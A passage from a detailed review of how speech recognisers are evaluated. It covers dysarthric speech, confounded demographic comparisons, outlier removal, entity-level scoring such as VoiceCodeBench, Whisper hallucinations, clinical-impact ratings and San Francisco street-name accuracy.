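| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% | 36.3%, 48.1%, 56.1%, 64.8% |

The severity of a speaker's dysarthria matters far more than the choice of system. But each group has only two people, which is too few to estimate results for moderate dysarthria in general, and the "moderate" average combines two quite different people. The makers of the collection also assigned the severity labels without a standard clinical assessment.

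Averaging over speakers instead of utterances hardly changes these results. GPT-4o's error rate for severe dysarthria was 60.7% averaged over speakers and 60.1% averaged over utterances. The two rates are close because the one speaker with far fewer utterances than the rest had a rate near the average. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. GPT-4o wrote its transcripts in a language other than English for 38 of the 284 utterances from speakers with severe dysarthria, and a short instruction to transcribe the English speech verbatim lowered its error rate to about 55%.

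Alsayegh and Masood scored only 732 of the 3,154 recordings. Most of the excluded recordings were single words and short phrases, including "yes", "no" and "stop". They argue that voice-command systems often use a restricted vocabulary and would need a separate test. That is fair, but people who control their homes by voice because they cannot easily use their hands rely on such commands.

The leaderboard has begun to fill its gaps in accents. Its first private sets included Indian English, and it added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November 2026, as Bezzam reports. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes larger sets for Indian English and Hindi, with 4,888 speakers from hundreds of Indian districts and no overlap between the public and private speakers. Its analysis of Indian English shows that systems with almost identical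 overall scores can differ substantially from one region to another. A single score for Indian English can therefore obscure regional differences, just as a single score for English can obscure differences between accents.

### Why studies disagree about gender, age and first language

Researchers agree that recognisers do worse on children, but they agree on little else about which speakers are hard to recognise. Herron and colleagues list four studies in which women had higher error rates than men, four in which men had higher rates, and three in which the result depended on the subgroup. Most studies find more errors for non-native speakers, but at least one finds fewer. Results for older adults also conflict. In WildASR, older adults had low error rates in English and high ones in Chinese.

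Some of these conflicts may be real, since the studies cover several languages, including Arabic and Dutch, and a gap between men and women in one language may not exist in another. Herron and colleagues put more weight on differences in method, particularly confounding, where the groups being compared also differ in some other way that affects the errors.

Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong in one dialect and 20% in another, for men and women alike. If 60% of the men in a test speak the harder dialect but only 20% of the women do, the average error rate is 16% for men and 12% for women. This gap comes entirely from the difference in dialects.

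Fair-speech is a collection of voice commands that 593 paid speakers phrased in their own words. Veliche and colleagues, who published it in 2024, found that the error rate was twice as high for men as for women. This difference probably arose at least partly because the men in the collection were far more likely to be African American, though Veliche and colleagues suggested that men are generally harder to recognise.

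Herron and colleagues reanalysed Fair-speech with three recognisers that anyone can download. They first considered each attribute separately, and their results matched the published ones but looked odd. The recognisers made more errors on people aged 31 to 45 than on any other age group, although voices change little in middle age. They also did better than average on several groups of non-native speakers. The researchers treat an unexplained gap between middle-aged groups as a warning that the groups differ in something besides age.

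They then analysed combinations of attributes instead of one attribute at a time (an intersectional analysis). To isolate the effect of age, for example, they compared only groups that matched in gender, ethnicity, first language and social background. The differences by age disappeared, and those by gender were no longer significant. Only ethnicity still mattered, with higher error rates for Black speakers and lower ones for white speakers.

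A further comparison, using only ethnicity and first language, explained why non-native speakers had looked surprisingly easy to recognise. Black native English speakers had a higher error rate than every other group under all three recognisers, which raised the average error rate for native speakers.

This is good evidence for the ethnic gap, since it appears under three different recognisers. The evidence that gender and age have no broad effect is weaker, because each further attribute splits the speakers into smaller groups, which can hide real differences as well as produce false ones. Two genders, three age bands, four ethnic groups and two categories of first language make 48 combinations, which would take 1,680 people at 35 each. Fair-speech has enough people for only 16 groups of that size, even if they were spread evenly.

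Small groups also cause a problem when researchers look for the group with the highest error rate. For Whisper, that was one group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although its error rate for Native Hawaiians as a whole was much lower than for Black speakers. Herron and colleagues used a formula to check that each group had enough speakers, but they used the observed difference as d. A group with an extreme average therefore needs fewer speakers to qualify, and small groups are more likely to have extreme averages. They acknowledge that this raises the risk of error. Choosing d before looking at the results would avoid this problem.

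Differences in what people say can also confound a comparison. If one group reads harder sentences, it will have more errors regardless of voice. Researchers can give everyone the same text or, as Koenecke and colleagues did, use a language model to measure how predictable each group's sentences are. Matching the text isolates the effect of voice, but it can leave out part of the disadvantage that people face in real use. Someone whose dialect has its own grammar uses that grammar on the phone, and a recogniser with a strong language prior may transcribe it as standard grammar.

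Herron and colleagues suggest that future tests use computer-generated voices, which could say identical sentences with only the accent or age changed. In WildASR, though, testing with such voices underestimated Whisper's errors on children's speech.

No analysis can control for an attribute that nobody recorded. Among Wormald and Harrington's thirteen men, for example, CrisperWhisper did better on the nine from Punjabi families than on the four from Anglo families, the opposite of what one might expect from its likely training data. But Matthew and one other of the four had a loose way of speaking. A dataset that recorded only age, gender and family background would have shown an ethnic gap, though much of the difference probably came from how these two men speak.

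### Whether to remove outlier speakers

One way to handle unusual speakers is to exclude them. Some people in Fair-speech had average error rates above 100%, which Herron and colleagues attribute to peculiarities of those speakers. In each analysis they removed every speaker, and every utterance of a speaker, more than three standard deviations from the mean. They did this because they wanted to measure the group, and one extreme person can determine the average of a small group.

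The rule would remove Matthew from the thirteen men because his published rate is just over three standard deviations above the mean.

| | All thirteen men | Without Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | 9.9% | about 8% |
| Median error rate | between 6% and 8.5% | between 6% and 8.5% |
| Men with an error rate above 30% | 1 of 13 | 0 of 12 |

Excluding outliers brings the mean closer to what most of the men experience, as Herron and colleagues intended, but the median was already close to that with everyone included. Error rates cannot fall below zero but can rise very high, so outliers are nearly always people with many errors, and removing them almost always makes a system look better.

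Anyone testing reliability needs to find the deleted people. Wormald and Harrington call Matthew's poor result "completely predictable" from his way of speaking and regard his speech as the limit of what can reasonably be expected of the system. A developer may accept that, but a company about to put the system on its phone line needs to know that some callers with no speech disorder will have a third of their words transcribed wrongly, even on a good microphone in a quiet room.

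Deleting a clip is justified if the recording is broken or the reference transcript belongs to another clip, because the result would not measure the recogniser's accuracy. Somebody who listens to the clip can usually identify these faults, but a numerical cut-off cannot separate them from valid recordings that are hard to recognise. Herron and colleagues also removed all recordings with a signal less than 10 decibels above the noise, although they note that poorer speakers in Fair-speech are more likely to have noisy recordings. Their results therefore describe those speakers under better conditions than many of them have.

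Alsayegh and Masood handled extreme outputs more gently, by capping each utterance's error rate at 100%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. Without the cap, that output would have added more than 170 percentage points to the model's average error rate for severe dysarthria. The cap kept both the speaker and the failure in the results, but it scored a transcript thousands of words too long the same as an empty one.

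It takes more speakers to find the people for whom a system fails than to compare averages. One failure among thirteen men is compatible with a true failure rate of 0.2% to 36% among similar men. If a recogniser fails badly for one user in twenty, a random sample of 35 people has an 83% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance.

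## How averaging hides errors on the words that matter

Even for one speaker, the word error rate (WER) weights every word equally, although most tasks depend on only a few of them. A taxi dispatcher needs the street and house number, but not "um, could you please". A critical entity is a name, number, code or command that the system must transcribe exactly for the task to succeed.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 words, of which 200 belong to critical entities.

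| | Words | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical words | 200 | 44% | 88 |
| Other words | 9,800 | 4% | 392 |
| All words | 10,000 | 4.8% | 480 |

The system has a low overall WER but gets nearly half of the critical words wrong. If its developer corrected all of those mistakes, 392 other errors would remain and the WER would fall only to 3.92%. A rival developer who ignored the critical words and removed a quarter of the other errors would reach 3.82% and rank higher on a leaderboard.

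WER also does not show how errors are distributed. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a rate of 9% on a message of eleven sentences of similar length could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten perfect sentences and one missing.

### Several values in one call

Most calls involve more than one critical entity. If a system gets the caller's name right 90% of the time, and likewise the street and the pick-up time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in

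0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of calls. More than a quarter of the calls contain a mistake. To get all three right in 90% of calls, the system would need about 96.5% on each.

A system that recognises each digit correctly 99% of the time gets a ten-digit phone number right only 90.4% of the time.

Errors tend to cluster by caller. The share of calls free of mistakes would be 90% if errors always fell in the same calls, and only 70% if they never fell in the same call.

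### VoiceCodeBench

In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured how often recognisers preserve the exact values that other software needs. They work at Besimple AI, which funded the study, but none of the 19 systems they tested is the company's own.

The test has 300 English recordings by 85 speakers, totaling 5.59 hours. They contain 1,482 values of 26 types, such as phone numbers, dates, web addresses, file paths and typed commands. The makers invented a set of values for each recording, then wrote a workplace message around it with help from a language model. Paid contributors read the messages aloud and pronounced the symbols, so the command option `--dry-run` became "double dash dry dash run". The makers checked every recording and had the faulty ones redone. The systems received only the audio, without word lists or hints about the topic.

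A value counts as recovered if the transcript contains enough evidence to reconstruct it uniquely. The format may differ, but the value must be the same.

| Correct value | Transcript | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| 212-555-0104 | 212 555 0104 | Yes, only the format differs |
| --dry-run | dry run | No, the symbols are missing |
| .env.provision.local | .env.provision | No, the ending is missing |
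| 500 mg | 500 micrograms | No, the unit is wrong |

A language model, GPT-5.5, applies these rules. For each value, it returns a verdict, the part of the transcript that supports the verdict, and a reason. People reviewed 200 of its decisions and agreed with all of them, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The sample also came from the first release, which covered only 12 of the 19 systems.

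The Open ASR Leaderboard added the test on 2 December 2026, with a different judge, a fixed version of the freely downloadable model Qwen3.8-27B. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper recovered 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. Their entity error rates, meaning the share of critical entities transcribed wrongly, were therefore 12.7% and 21.2%.

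This pair is a weaker example than it seems. When Baumgartner and colleagues calculated WER accepting each value in either its spoken or its written form, Whisper had 5.8% and Parakeet 9.3%, which ranks the two systems correctly. But the full results include other pairs of systems with equal WERs and very different entity scores.

| System | WER | Values recovered | Recordings with every value recovered |
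|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro, whole files | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe | 5.9% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI gpt-transcribe | 6.1% | 89.3% | 61.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro, live audio | 6.1% | 78.3% | 33.0% |
| Cartesia Ink 2 | 9.3% | 90.1% | 63.7% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 9.3% | 78.6% | 37.3% |

The system with the lowest word error rate (WER) ranked twelfth in values recovered. Cartesia's system recovered more of the values, even though its WER was more than twice that of the first system.

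Across all 19 systems, the rank correlation between WER and values recovered was −0.28, where −1 would mean that a lower WER always went with more values recovered and 0 would mean no relation. This estimate is uncertain because the sample is small and several of the systems come from the same companies. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.65 and +0.2. The first version of the paper, with 12 systems and an ordinary WER, reported −0.73. The worst system had a WER of 57.3% and recovered 33.9% of the values. The safest reading is that WER separates very bad systems from good ones but is a poor guide to choosing among the good ones.

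Web addresses, commands, file paths, postal addresses and email addresses make up 18% of the values but 51.5% of the failures. The median system recovered 55% of the postal addresses, with a range of 27.5% to 77.5% across systems, although there were only 40 of these addresses. The systems recovered 93.7% of amounts, dates, times and other numbers.

The next table shows how errors compound in the recordings. It pools all 19 systems and compares the share of recordings in which every value was recovered with the share expected if errors were independent.

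| Values per recording | Values recovered | Every value recovered | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.6% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 52.7% | 44.3% |
| 5–6 | 83.3% | 51.2% | 39.1% |
| 7–8 | 84.8% | 41.4% | 30.3% |

Accuracy on single values hardly changes from row to row, but the share of flawless recordings falls by a third. Errors tend to occur in the same recordings, partly because the table mixes good and bad systems and easy and hard topics. For the best system alone, the expected share of flawless recordings is 66% if errors are independent, and the measured share is 68.7%. Multiplying the accuracies of the single values is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for a single good system.

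The recordings are carefully read dictation and contain a value about every 14 seconds, which is probably more often than in most speech. The scores also weight every error equally, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong path to a test file.

### Rare and severe errors

An entity score covers only the values on its list. A system could therefore hallucinate elsewhere in the transcript, producing fluent text that nobody spoke, without lowering its score.

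For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 segments of recorded interviews through OpenAI's Whisper in April and May 2023. The 437 interviewees included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. The researchers looked for segments where two runs gave different transcripts and the output was longer than what the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

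"Careless Whisper" reports that the speech recognizer Whisper invented text in 187 audio segments, or 1.4% of those tested. It classifies 38% of the hallucinated transcripts as harmful because the invented text described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster or a website. In one segment, a speaker described somebody calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller.

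Invented passages barely affect the average word error rate (WER). The segments had about 14 words each, so if every invented passage were ten words long, all of them together would add about one percentage point to the WER. Slightly more errors on "the" and "a" might add as much.

Hallucinations were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of segments) than for the control group (1.2%). The researchers suspected that pauses contributed, because 41% of the average aphasia recording contained no speech, against 15% for the control group. They found a modest link in their statistical model, where going from 15% to 41% silence was associated with about 28% higher odds of a hallucination, with the other recorded factors held constant.

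In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers reran the 187 segments on which it had hallucinated, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. They found none on the same segments in systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The test could not really show this, because they had selected the segments for Whisper's failures and other systems may fail on different ones. Their 1.4% hallucination rate is also probably an undercount, since the method missed any hallucination that came out the same in both runs.

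*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) found hallucinations in three NVIDIA recognisers as well as four versions of Whisper. The study ran all seven systems on recordings of companies' earnings calls and selected the 3,611 clips on which they disagreed most. Paid annotators then marked any transcribed text with no phonetic counterpart in the audio. Depending on the system, 21.4% to 43.8% of the transcripts contained a hallucination.

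Those rates are high because the clips are hard, but they imply a minimum rate for ordinary audio of this kind. The clips came from a collection of 57,390 segments, and between 1.3% and 2.6% of that collection would contain a hallucination or a phrase stuck in a loop even if none of the other segments did.

Many of these hallucinations are harmless. Ten stock phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", account for 55% of a typical system's hallucinations. But GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of hallucinations as severe for three of the systems, and more than 38% for three others. Some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, so discarding transcripts with high error rates would not remove them all.

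The hallucination rate depends heavily on the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates for eight systems on standard benchmark speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) covers noise-only recordings, for which the correct output is empty. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) uses several collections of sounds without speech, and defines a hallucination partly by the model's own confidence scores.

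| Audio | Systems | Share of clips with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark speech, English | Eight systems built on language models | 0.007–0.014% |
| Benchmark speech, two languages mixed | The same eight | 0.26–1.78% |
| Noise only | Qwen3-ASR, FunASR, Seed-ASR | 25.2–29.3% |
| Sounds without speech | Whisper large-v3 | 86.8% |

The English figures take only two values, one double the other, which suggests that each system hallucinated on just one or two clips. Hallucinations on clean English speech now seem to be very rare. But benchmark clips are almost always chosen to contain speech, and a phone line also carries traffic noise, hold music and silence while the caller looks for an address. If a system invents a sentence during that silence, it can send a taxi to an address the caller never gave.

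One remedy is to put a speech detector in front of the recogniser to drop any audio classified as silent. But when Mansoor and colleagues did this with Whisper, its WER on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, because the detector also discarded much of the whispering.

Whisper's faults also matter for other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) lists models trained on transcripts generated by Whisper, and describes Whisper as still the default open recogniser.

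Rare errors are also easy to miss in testing. If a system produces a dangerous transcript once in 500 clips, a 300-clip test has a 55% chance of producing none.

### Averaging over people

Averaging over speakers can hide errors just as averaging over words can. In *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, Katkov and Liotta (2026) calculated the WER of Whisper small, one of the lighter versions of Whisper, for each speaker in three collections. One of these, Common Voice, consists of recordings that volunteers made on their own devices. Its speakers are anonymous, so the researchers grouped the recordings by contributor ID, which may not always correspond to one person.

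| | Common Voice | LibriSpeech | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors or speakers | 9,139 | 1,949 | 260 |
| Mean WER | 7.89% | 5.01% | 11.37% |
| Median | 6.42% | 4.45% | 10.82% |
| 90th percentile | 15.28% | 8.43% | 15.23% |
| 99th percentile | 31.58% | 13.85% | 22.75% |
| Share with a WER above 20% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

On Common Voice, the typical contributor has a lower error rate than the mean, but one in ten has about twice the mean or more, and one in a hundred has four times the mean or more. That last group is about 91 of the 9,139 contributors, each with nearly a third or more of their words transcribed incorrectly.

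VoxPopuli has a higher mean error rate than Common Voice, but error rates for the worst-served 1% of contributors are much higher on Common Voice. The share of contributors with error rates above 20% is also nearly twice as large there, the opposite of what someone would expect from the means.

Some of this spread is chance, since the researchers tested on only a fifth of each person's recordings and the average contributor has about 150. Larger versions of Whisper also do better overall on Common Voice. Still, a prospective user learns much more from two numbers, such as the median and the 99th percentile, than from one.

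### Other ways to score a transcript

Entity error rate is the obvious alternative to WER when a task's critical entities are known. It is easy to interpret because each error is a value that somebody must correct. But somebody must first choose the critical words and mark them in the reference transcripts, and the metric doesn't count errors in any other words. If only street names are marked, it would not count a missing "don't" in "don't send the taxi yet".

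Meaning-based scores do not need the list. One kind uses a language model to turn the reference transcript and the system's output into strings of numbers and measures how close they are. Another uses a model trained on logical inference to judge whether each text implies the other. Both kinds should penalize swapping "car" for "cab" only slightly and reversing the meaning heavily.

A third approach is to ask experts how much harm each error could do. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical conversations and compared their ratings with 28 automatic scores. Several of the researchers work at Ufonia, a company whose automated agent phones patients after cataract surgery. The study used 21 real Ufonia calls, transcribed by a Google system, and 21 mock consultations with family doctors, transcribed by a Deepgram system.

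From these they took 298 patient utterances that contained at least one error. Two eye doctors read each utterance in context, first as spoken and then as transcribed, and rated the difference:

- 0 if it did not change their understanding of the patient's condition
- 1 if it changed their understanding with minimal clinical impact
- 2 if it changed their understanding with significant clinical impact

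The doctors agreed on 79% of the utterances. Most disagreements were between 0 and 1, and they settled them by discussion.

Kendall's tau measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of items in the same order, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. The table shows the size of tau between several scores and the doctors' ratings.

| Score | How it compares the texts | Tau |
|---|---|---|
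| WER | Words | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | Letters | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | Closeness in meaning, word by word | 0.23 |
| SimCSE | Closeness in meaning, whole sentence | 0.37 |
| BLEURT | Model trained on people's quality ratings | 0.37 |
| Smallest inference model | Whether each text implies the other | 0.42 |

WER is only weakly related to clinical impact. The inference model does about twice as well, but BERTScore, which is also meant to capture meaning, is hardly better than counting letters.

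One patient, asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, answered "not throat" and then described feeling something in the lips. The system transcribed "not throat" as "not so". Doctors rated the error as significant, since a closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction and the transcript no longer ruled out that symptom. The word error rate (WER) was 11.8%. Another patient, asked about nausea, said they had been "feeling fine", which the system transcribed as "sitting fine". This error was harmless, but the WER was 33.3%. The "not so" transcript did better on all 28 automatic scores.

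The correlations probably understate how useful WER is. The study excluded every utterance that the system had transcribed perfectly and added extra ones with high error rates. Among all utterances, a WER of zero would correctly predict no harm for a large share. The doctors' scale also has only three levels, so many utterances tie, and the usual form of tau cannot reach 1 even for a score that separates the levels perfectly. The comparison between scores is still more reliable than the absolute values, and the findings about WER are most relevant to transcripts that already contain an error.

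Expert ratings are too slow for routine use, so Ellis and colleagues developed an automated substitute. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the doctors' ratings for 218 utterances and used a program to improve its instructions, with a heavy penalty for missing a dangerous error. On 50 new utterances, the model matched the ratings the doctors had agreed on 90% of the time, compared with 94% for one doctor and 80% for the other. With only 50 utterances, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 82% to 96%. The doctors also had an advantage, since those ratings came from their own discussion.

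Other models did much worse than Gemini with the same instructions. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini averaged 0.79, GPT-5 scored 0.46 and a small Llama model scored 0.14. The instructions had been tuned for Gemini, which explains part of the gap.

A language model that judges one kind of error well may fail on another. Barański and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the correct text and asked it to spot hallucinations in the output of Whisper large-v3. It caught 63% of them, but about 70% of its alarms were false. Simple classifiers that used Whisper's internal signals, without the correct text, were more accurate.

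### The case for WER

WER has remained in use despite decades of such criticism for good reasons, one of which is that it takes little work to compute. Once a reference transcript exists, a short program can score many systems in seconds, while the clinical study needed two doctors with seven and eight years of experience to read 298 utterances.

WER also does not depend on the application. A taxi company, a clinic and a broadcaster would each list different critical entities, so scores based on those lists could not be compared. WER needs no such list, so it allows comparisons between systems, languages and years. Developers also have no short list of words to train for at the expense of the rest.

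WER is also more precise than the error rate on critical words, because it uses all the data. In the example at the start of this section, with 10,000 words and 200 critical ones, the margin of error would be about ±0.4 percentage points for WER and ±7 points for the critical-word rate, if errors were independent. An engineer can often tell from WER whether a small change to the system helped, but almost never from the critical-word rate.

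The same two texts and the same normalisation rules always give the same WER, whereas a language model's verdict can change when its supplier updates or withdraws the model. In practice the rules vary, which limits this advantage. When Besimple and the Open ASR Leaderboard scored Whisper and Parakeet on the same 300 recordings, Whisper's WER was 5.8% in one scoring and about 10% in the other. The share of values recovered differed by no more than 0.3 points for either system, even though the judges were different. An entity score with clear rules can therefore be more stable than a WER whose rules vary.

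Baumgartner and colleagues recommend keeping WER as a measure of general transcript quality and adding entity scores where software acts on the result. Relying on WER alone matters less when a person reads the transcript. Someone reading meeting notes can usually repair a garbled file path from memory, and might reasonably choose the AssemblyAI system with the lowest WER. A program that has to run the command or dispatch the car cannot make that repair. For its operator, choosing OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe instead would raise the share of recordings that need no repair from 50.3% to 68.7%.

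## Street names: a test on short, high-stakes utterances

A taxi request is a high-stakes utterance, meaning that mistranscribing it leads to a costly or dangerous action. If the software gets the street name wrong, the car goes to the wrong place unless somebody notices in time. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) measured how often speech recognisers correctly transcribe street names spoken by people in the United States.

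### The recordings and the fifteen systems

The researchers recruited 80 paid participants through Prolific and dropped two whose recordings were too noisy. The remaining 78 had 13 primary languages between them. Each person read the same 29 sentences of the form "I'm on Alemany", giving 2,262 clips. The sentences named San Francisco's boulevards, such as Geary, Sloat, Junipero Serra and Cesar Chavez, except for Skyline, which the researchers left out by accident. Boulevards are main roads, so their names probably appear more often in a recogniser's training data than those of most streets in the city.

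| Company | Systems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Deepgram | Nova-2, Nova-3, Telephony, and the general and phone-call versions of Base and Enhanced | 7 |
| OpenAI | Whisper tiny, base, small, medium and large | 5 |
| Google | Chirp 2 and Chirp 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-multimodal | 1 |

The researchers scored only the street name and accepted any spelling that sounds the same, so "Caesar Chavez" counted as correct. To apply this rule, they reviewed the systems' transcripts by hand and made a short list of acceptable variants.

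On average, the systems got 44% of the street names wrong, but that average combines very different systems. Whisper tiny has 39 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), about a fortieth as many as Whisper large. Deepgram's seven versions, several of them older products, make up nearly half of the average. Whisper base got a little over half of the names right. Whisper large got about 73% right, but it ran about seven times slower and needed about ten times as much memory.

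An operator choosing a system should therefore look at that system's error rate, and 44% is a poor estimate of it. Whisper large's error rate of 27% still means more than one wrong street in four requests.

Even the average is uncertain. Together AI's blog post *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), which presents the study as the company's own research, gives an average of 39% for the same number of clips, speakers and systems. Neither publication explains the difference.

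### How 14% and 27% can both be true

Zhou and colleagues contrast Whisper large's 27% error rate on street names with its word error rate (WER) of 14%. The two rates are compatible because everyone read "I'm on" followed by a street name, and WER counts all of those words. Of the 29 street names, 14 have one word and 15 have two, so "I'm on" makes up two of the three or four words in each clip.

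| Spoken | Transcript | Wrong words | WER | Street name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm on Font | I'm on Bont | 1 of 3 | 33% | Wrong |
| I'm on Cesar Chavez | I'm on Caesar Chavez | 1 of 4 | 25% | Right |
| I'm on Twin Peaks | I'm on Twinpeaks | 2 of 4 | 50% | Right |

The transcript with the highest WER in this table would still get the taxi to the right street.

A hundred typical clips contain about 352 words, 200 of which are "I'm" and "on". If the system gets 27 of the 100 names wrong, and every word in those names is wrong, it makes about 41 word errors, a WER of 11.6%. A WER of 14% is about 49 errors, and misheard openings, extra words and harmless spelling differences could easily account for the other eight. A system that got every name wrong but "I'm on" right every time would have a WER of only 43%.

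This arithmetic assumes that the 14% comes from the street-name clips. Zhou and colleagues call it the "overall" WER, which fits that assumption, but Together AI calls it Whisper large's "general" WER, which suggests other recordings. If so, the comparison would mix a difference in clips with a difference in scoring. Either way, the 27% is more useful to a dispatcher, because WER weights every word equally, so "I'm on" affects it more than the street does.

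### Why a street name is hard to recognise

Almost any noun could follow the words "I'm on", so a recogniser's language prior helps very little in identifying the next word. In a longer request, such as "I'm at the hospital on Geary, by the main entrance", the other words at least make a street name likely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate reliability on names partly because they consist mostly of longer speech, where a system can fill in unclear words from context.

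Tests on other kinds of speech also suggest that short inputs are harder. WildASR's utterances of fewer than six words had very high error rates. In *Vimarsha* (2026), which covers Indian languages, the best systems did much worse on clips under four seconds, and their error rates levelled off, at about 17 to 20%, only on clips longer than eight seconds. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports WER by length for an older recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, on three collections of emotional speech. WER was 41 to 73% on utterances of ten words or fewer and 25 to 39% on those of thirty or more. Short utterances in conversation are also often mumbled or interrupted, so length is not the only difference. The San Francisco clips avoid that problem because people read them aloud one at a time.

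The prior also favours common words over rare ones, as it does "Ann" over "Anh", and many street names are rare because they are surnames or come from another language. Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to classify 177,155 street names from US cities by origin, and it labelled 33% as non-English. They don't report checking the labels, so the share is approximate.

Names of foreign origin also have several pronunciations. Some people pronounce "Arguello" or "Junipero Serra" as in Spanish, and others follow English spelling rules. If a name appears only a few times in a recogniser's training data, the data may include only one of these pronunciations.

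It isn't clear how much of the 44% a human listener would avoid. The researchers listened to the recordings and judged that participants had pronounced the names recognisably, but they knew which name to expect. They did not ask anyone to transcribe the clips without knowing the answers. A San Francisco dispatcher would probably do very well, but a transcriber from another city might write "Slote" for "Sloat".

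### Telling the system what to expect

If lack of context is the problem, adding context should help. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the Whisper models and Phi-4, the systems that accept a written prompt.

They first added a sentence telling the system that the user was about to give an address. Accuracy hardly changed, because the systems became more likely to output a street name but it was still often the wrong one. This is to be expected, since the hint raises the prior probability of all street names, "Sloat" and "Sloan" alike, and so cannot help the system choose between them.

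The researchers then put all 29 street names in the prompt. Average accuracy rose to 76%, so the systems still got nearly one name in four wrong even though the prompt contained the correct name. The researchers describe this as a diagnostic upper bound, and conclude that the systems lack context and also have trouble telling similar-sounding names apart.

The conclusion is reasonable for these systems, but 76% isn't an upper bound for a dispatch system with a list. Whisper treats its prompt as text that came before the recording. Listing street names there makes them more likely, but Whisper can still write anything else, including words that aren't street names. A system that had to choose one of the 29 names could not make that mistake. The 76% is also an average that includes the smallest Whisper models.

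Other recognisers make better use of lists. *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) describes a speech model trained to use a list of words supplied with the audio. On the harder half of LibriSpeech's test recordings, a list of 200 words cut the error rate on the listed words from 20.5% to 5.8%. The overall WER fell only from 3.0% to 2.3%, because the listed words were about 4% of the total. The gains would probably be smaller on taxi calls, because the researchers took the names for their lists from the transcripts of the test speech, and the names occurred in audiobook sentences with plenty of context.

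Recent general-purpose models seem to gain less. *IndicContextEval* (2026) tests systems on speech in eight Indian languages with several kinds of written context. Lists of names in the language's own script helped most, reducing the error rate on names by 11.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and by 8.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

A dispatch company could easily get a list of valid names, since San Francisco Public Works' *Street Names* is a free download of every official street name in the city. But the full list is much longer than 29 names and contains more that sound alike, such as Sloat and Sloan. If a caller says "Sloat" and the system writes "Slope", software can correct it to the closest valid name. Software can't use the list to detect the error if the system writes "Sloan", because that is also a valid name.

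Software can also use more than the street name to identify a location. *SentinelAI* (2026) describes a system for emergency calls that compares reported places with a list of local landmarks and businesses, queries map services and uses details of the incident to choose between candidates. It also rates its confidence in each location. A taxi system could do something similar and pass doubtful addresses to a person.

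The simplest protection is to ask the caller to confirm the booking. Yelowsoft, which sells booking software to taxi companies, advertises an automated phone line that reads the booking back for confirmation and then sends a text message. Confirmation turns a wrong destination into a repeated question, which is much less harmful but still inconvenient. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, a caller would need 1/p attempts on average and would succeed within two attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

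| Accuracy on one attempt | Average number of attempts | Right within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.4 | 93% |
| 64% | 1.6 | 87% |
| 46% | 2.2 | 71% |

Real callers would do worse than this on the second attempt, because whatever made the system mishear the name the first time, such as the caller's accent, would still be there. Some would also confirm a wrong name that sounds nearly right, especially on a bad line.

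### Accuracy by first language

Zhou and colleagues asked participants for their primary spoken language and allowed more than one answer. Of the 78 participants, 19 named only English, 49 named English and another language, and 10 named only other languages. Averaged over the fifteen systems, accuracy was 64% for English-only speakers and 46% for non-English speakers. The gap appeared in the products of all four companies. The researchers found no significant effect of age or gender.

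The 46% accuracy almost certainly describes only the ten people who did not name English at all. The paper sometimes uses "non-English primary" for all 59 people outside the English-only group. But if those 59 had an accuracy of 46%, the average over all speakers would be 50%, not the 56% implied by the 44% error rate. The figures fit if the 49 multilingual speakers had an accuracy of about 55%.

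Ten people is far below the 35 per group that a comparison needs to detect a 10-point gap reliably. An 18-point gap is easier to detect. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference is

15 × √(1/10 + 1/19) = 5.9 points

so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the range would include zero. Testing fifteen systems doesn't make this range narrower, since all of them transcribed the same ten people.

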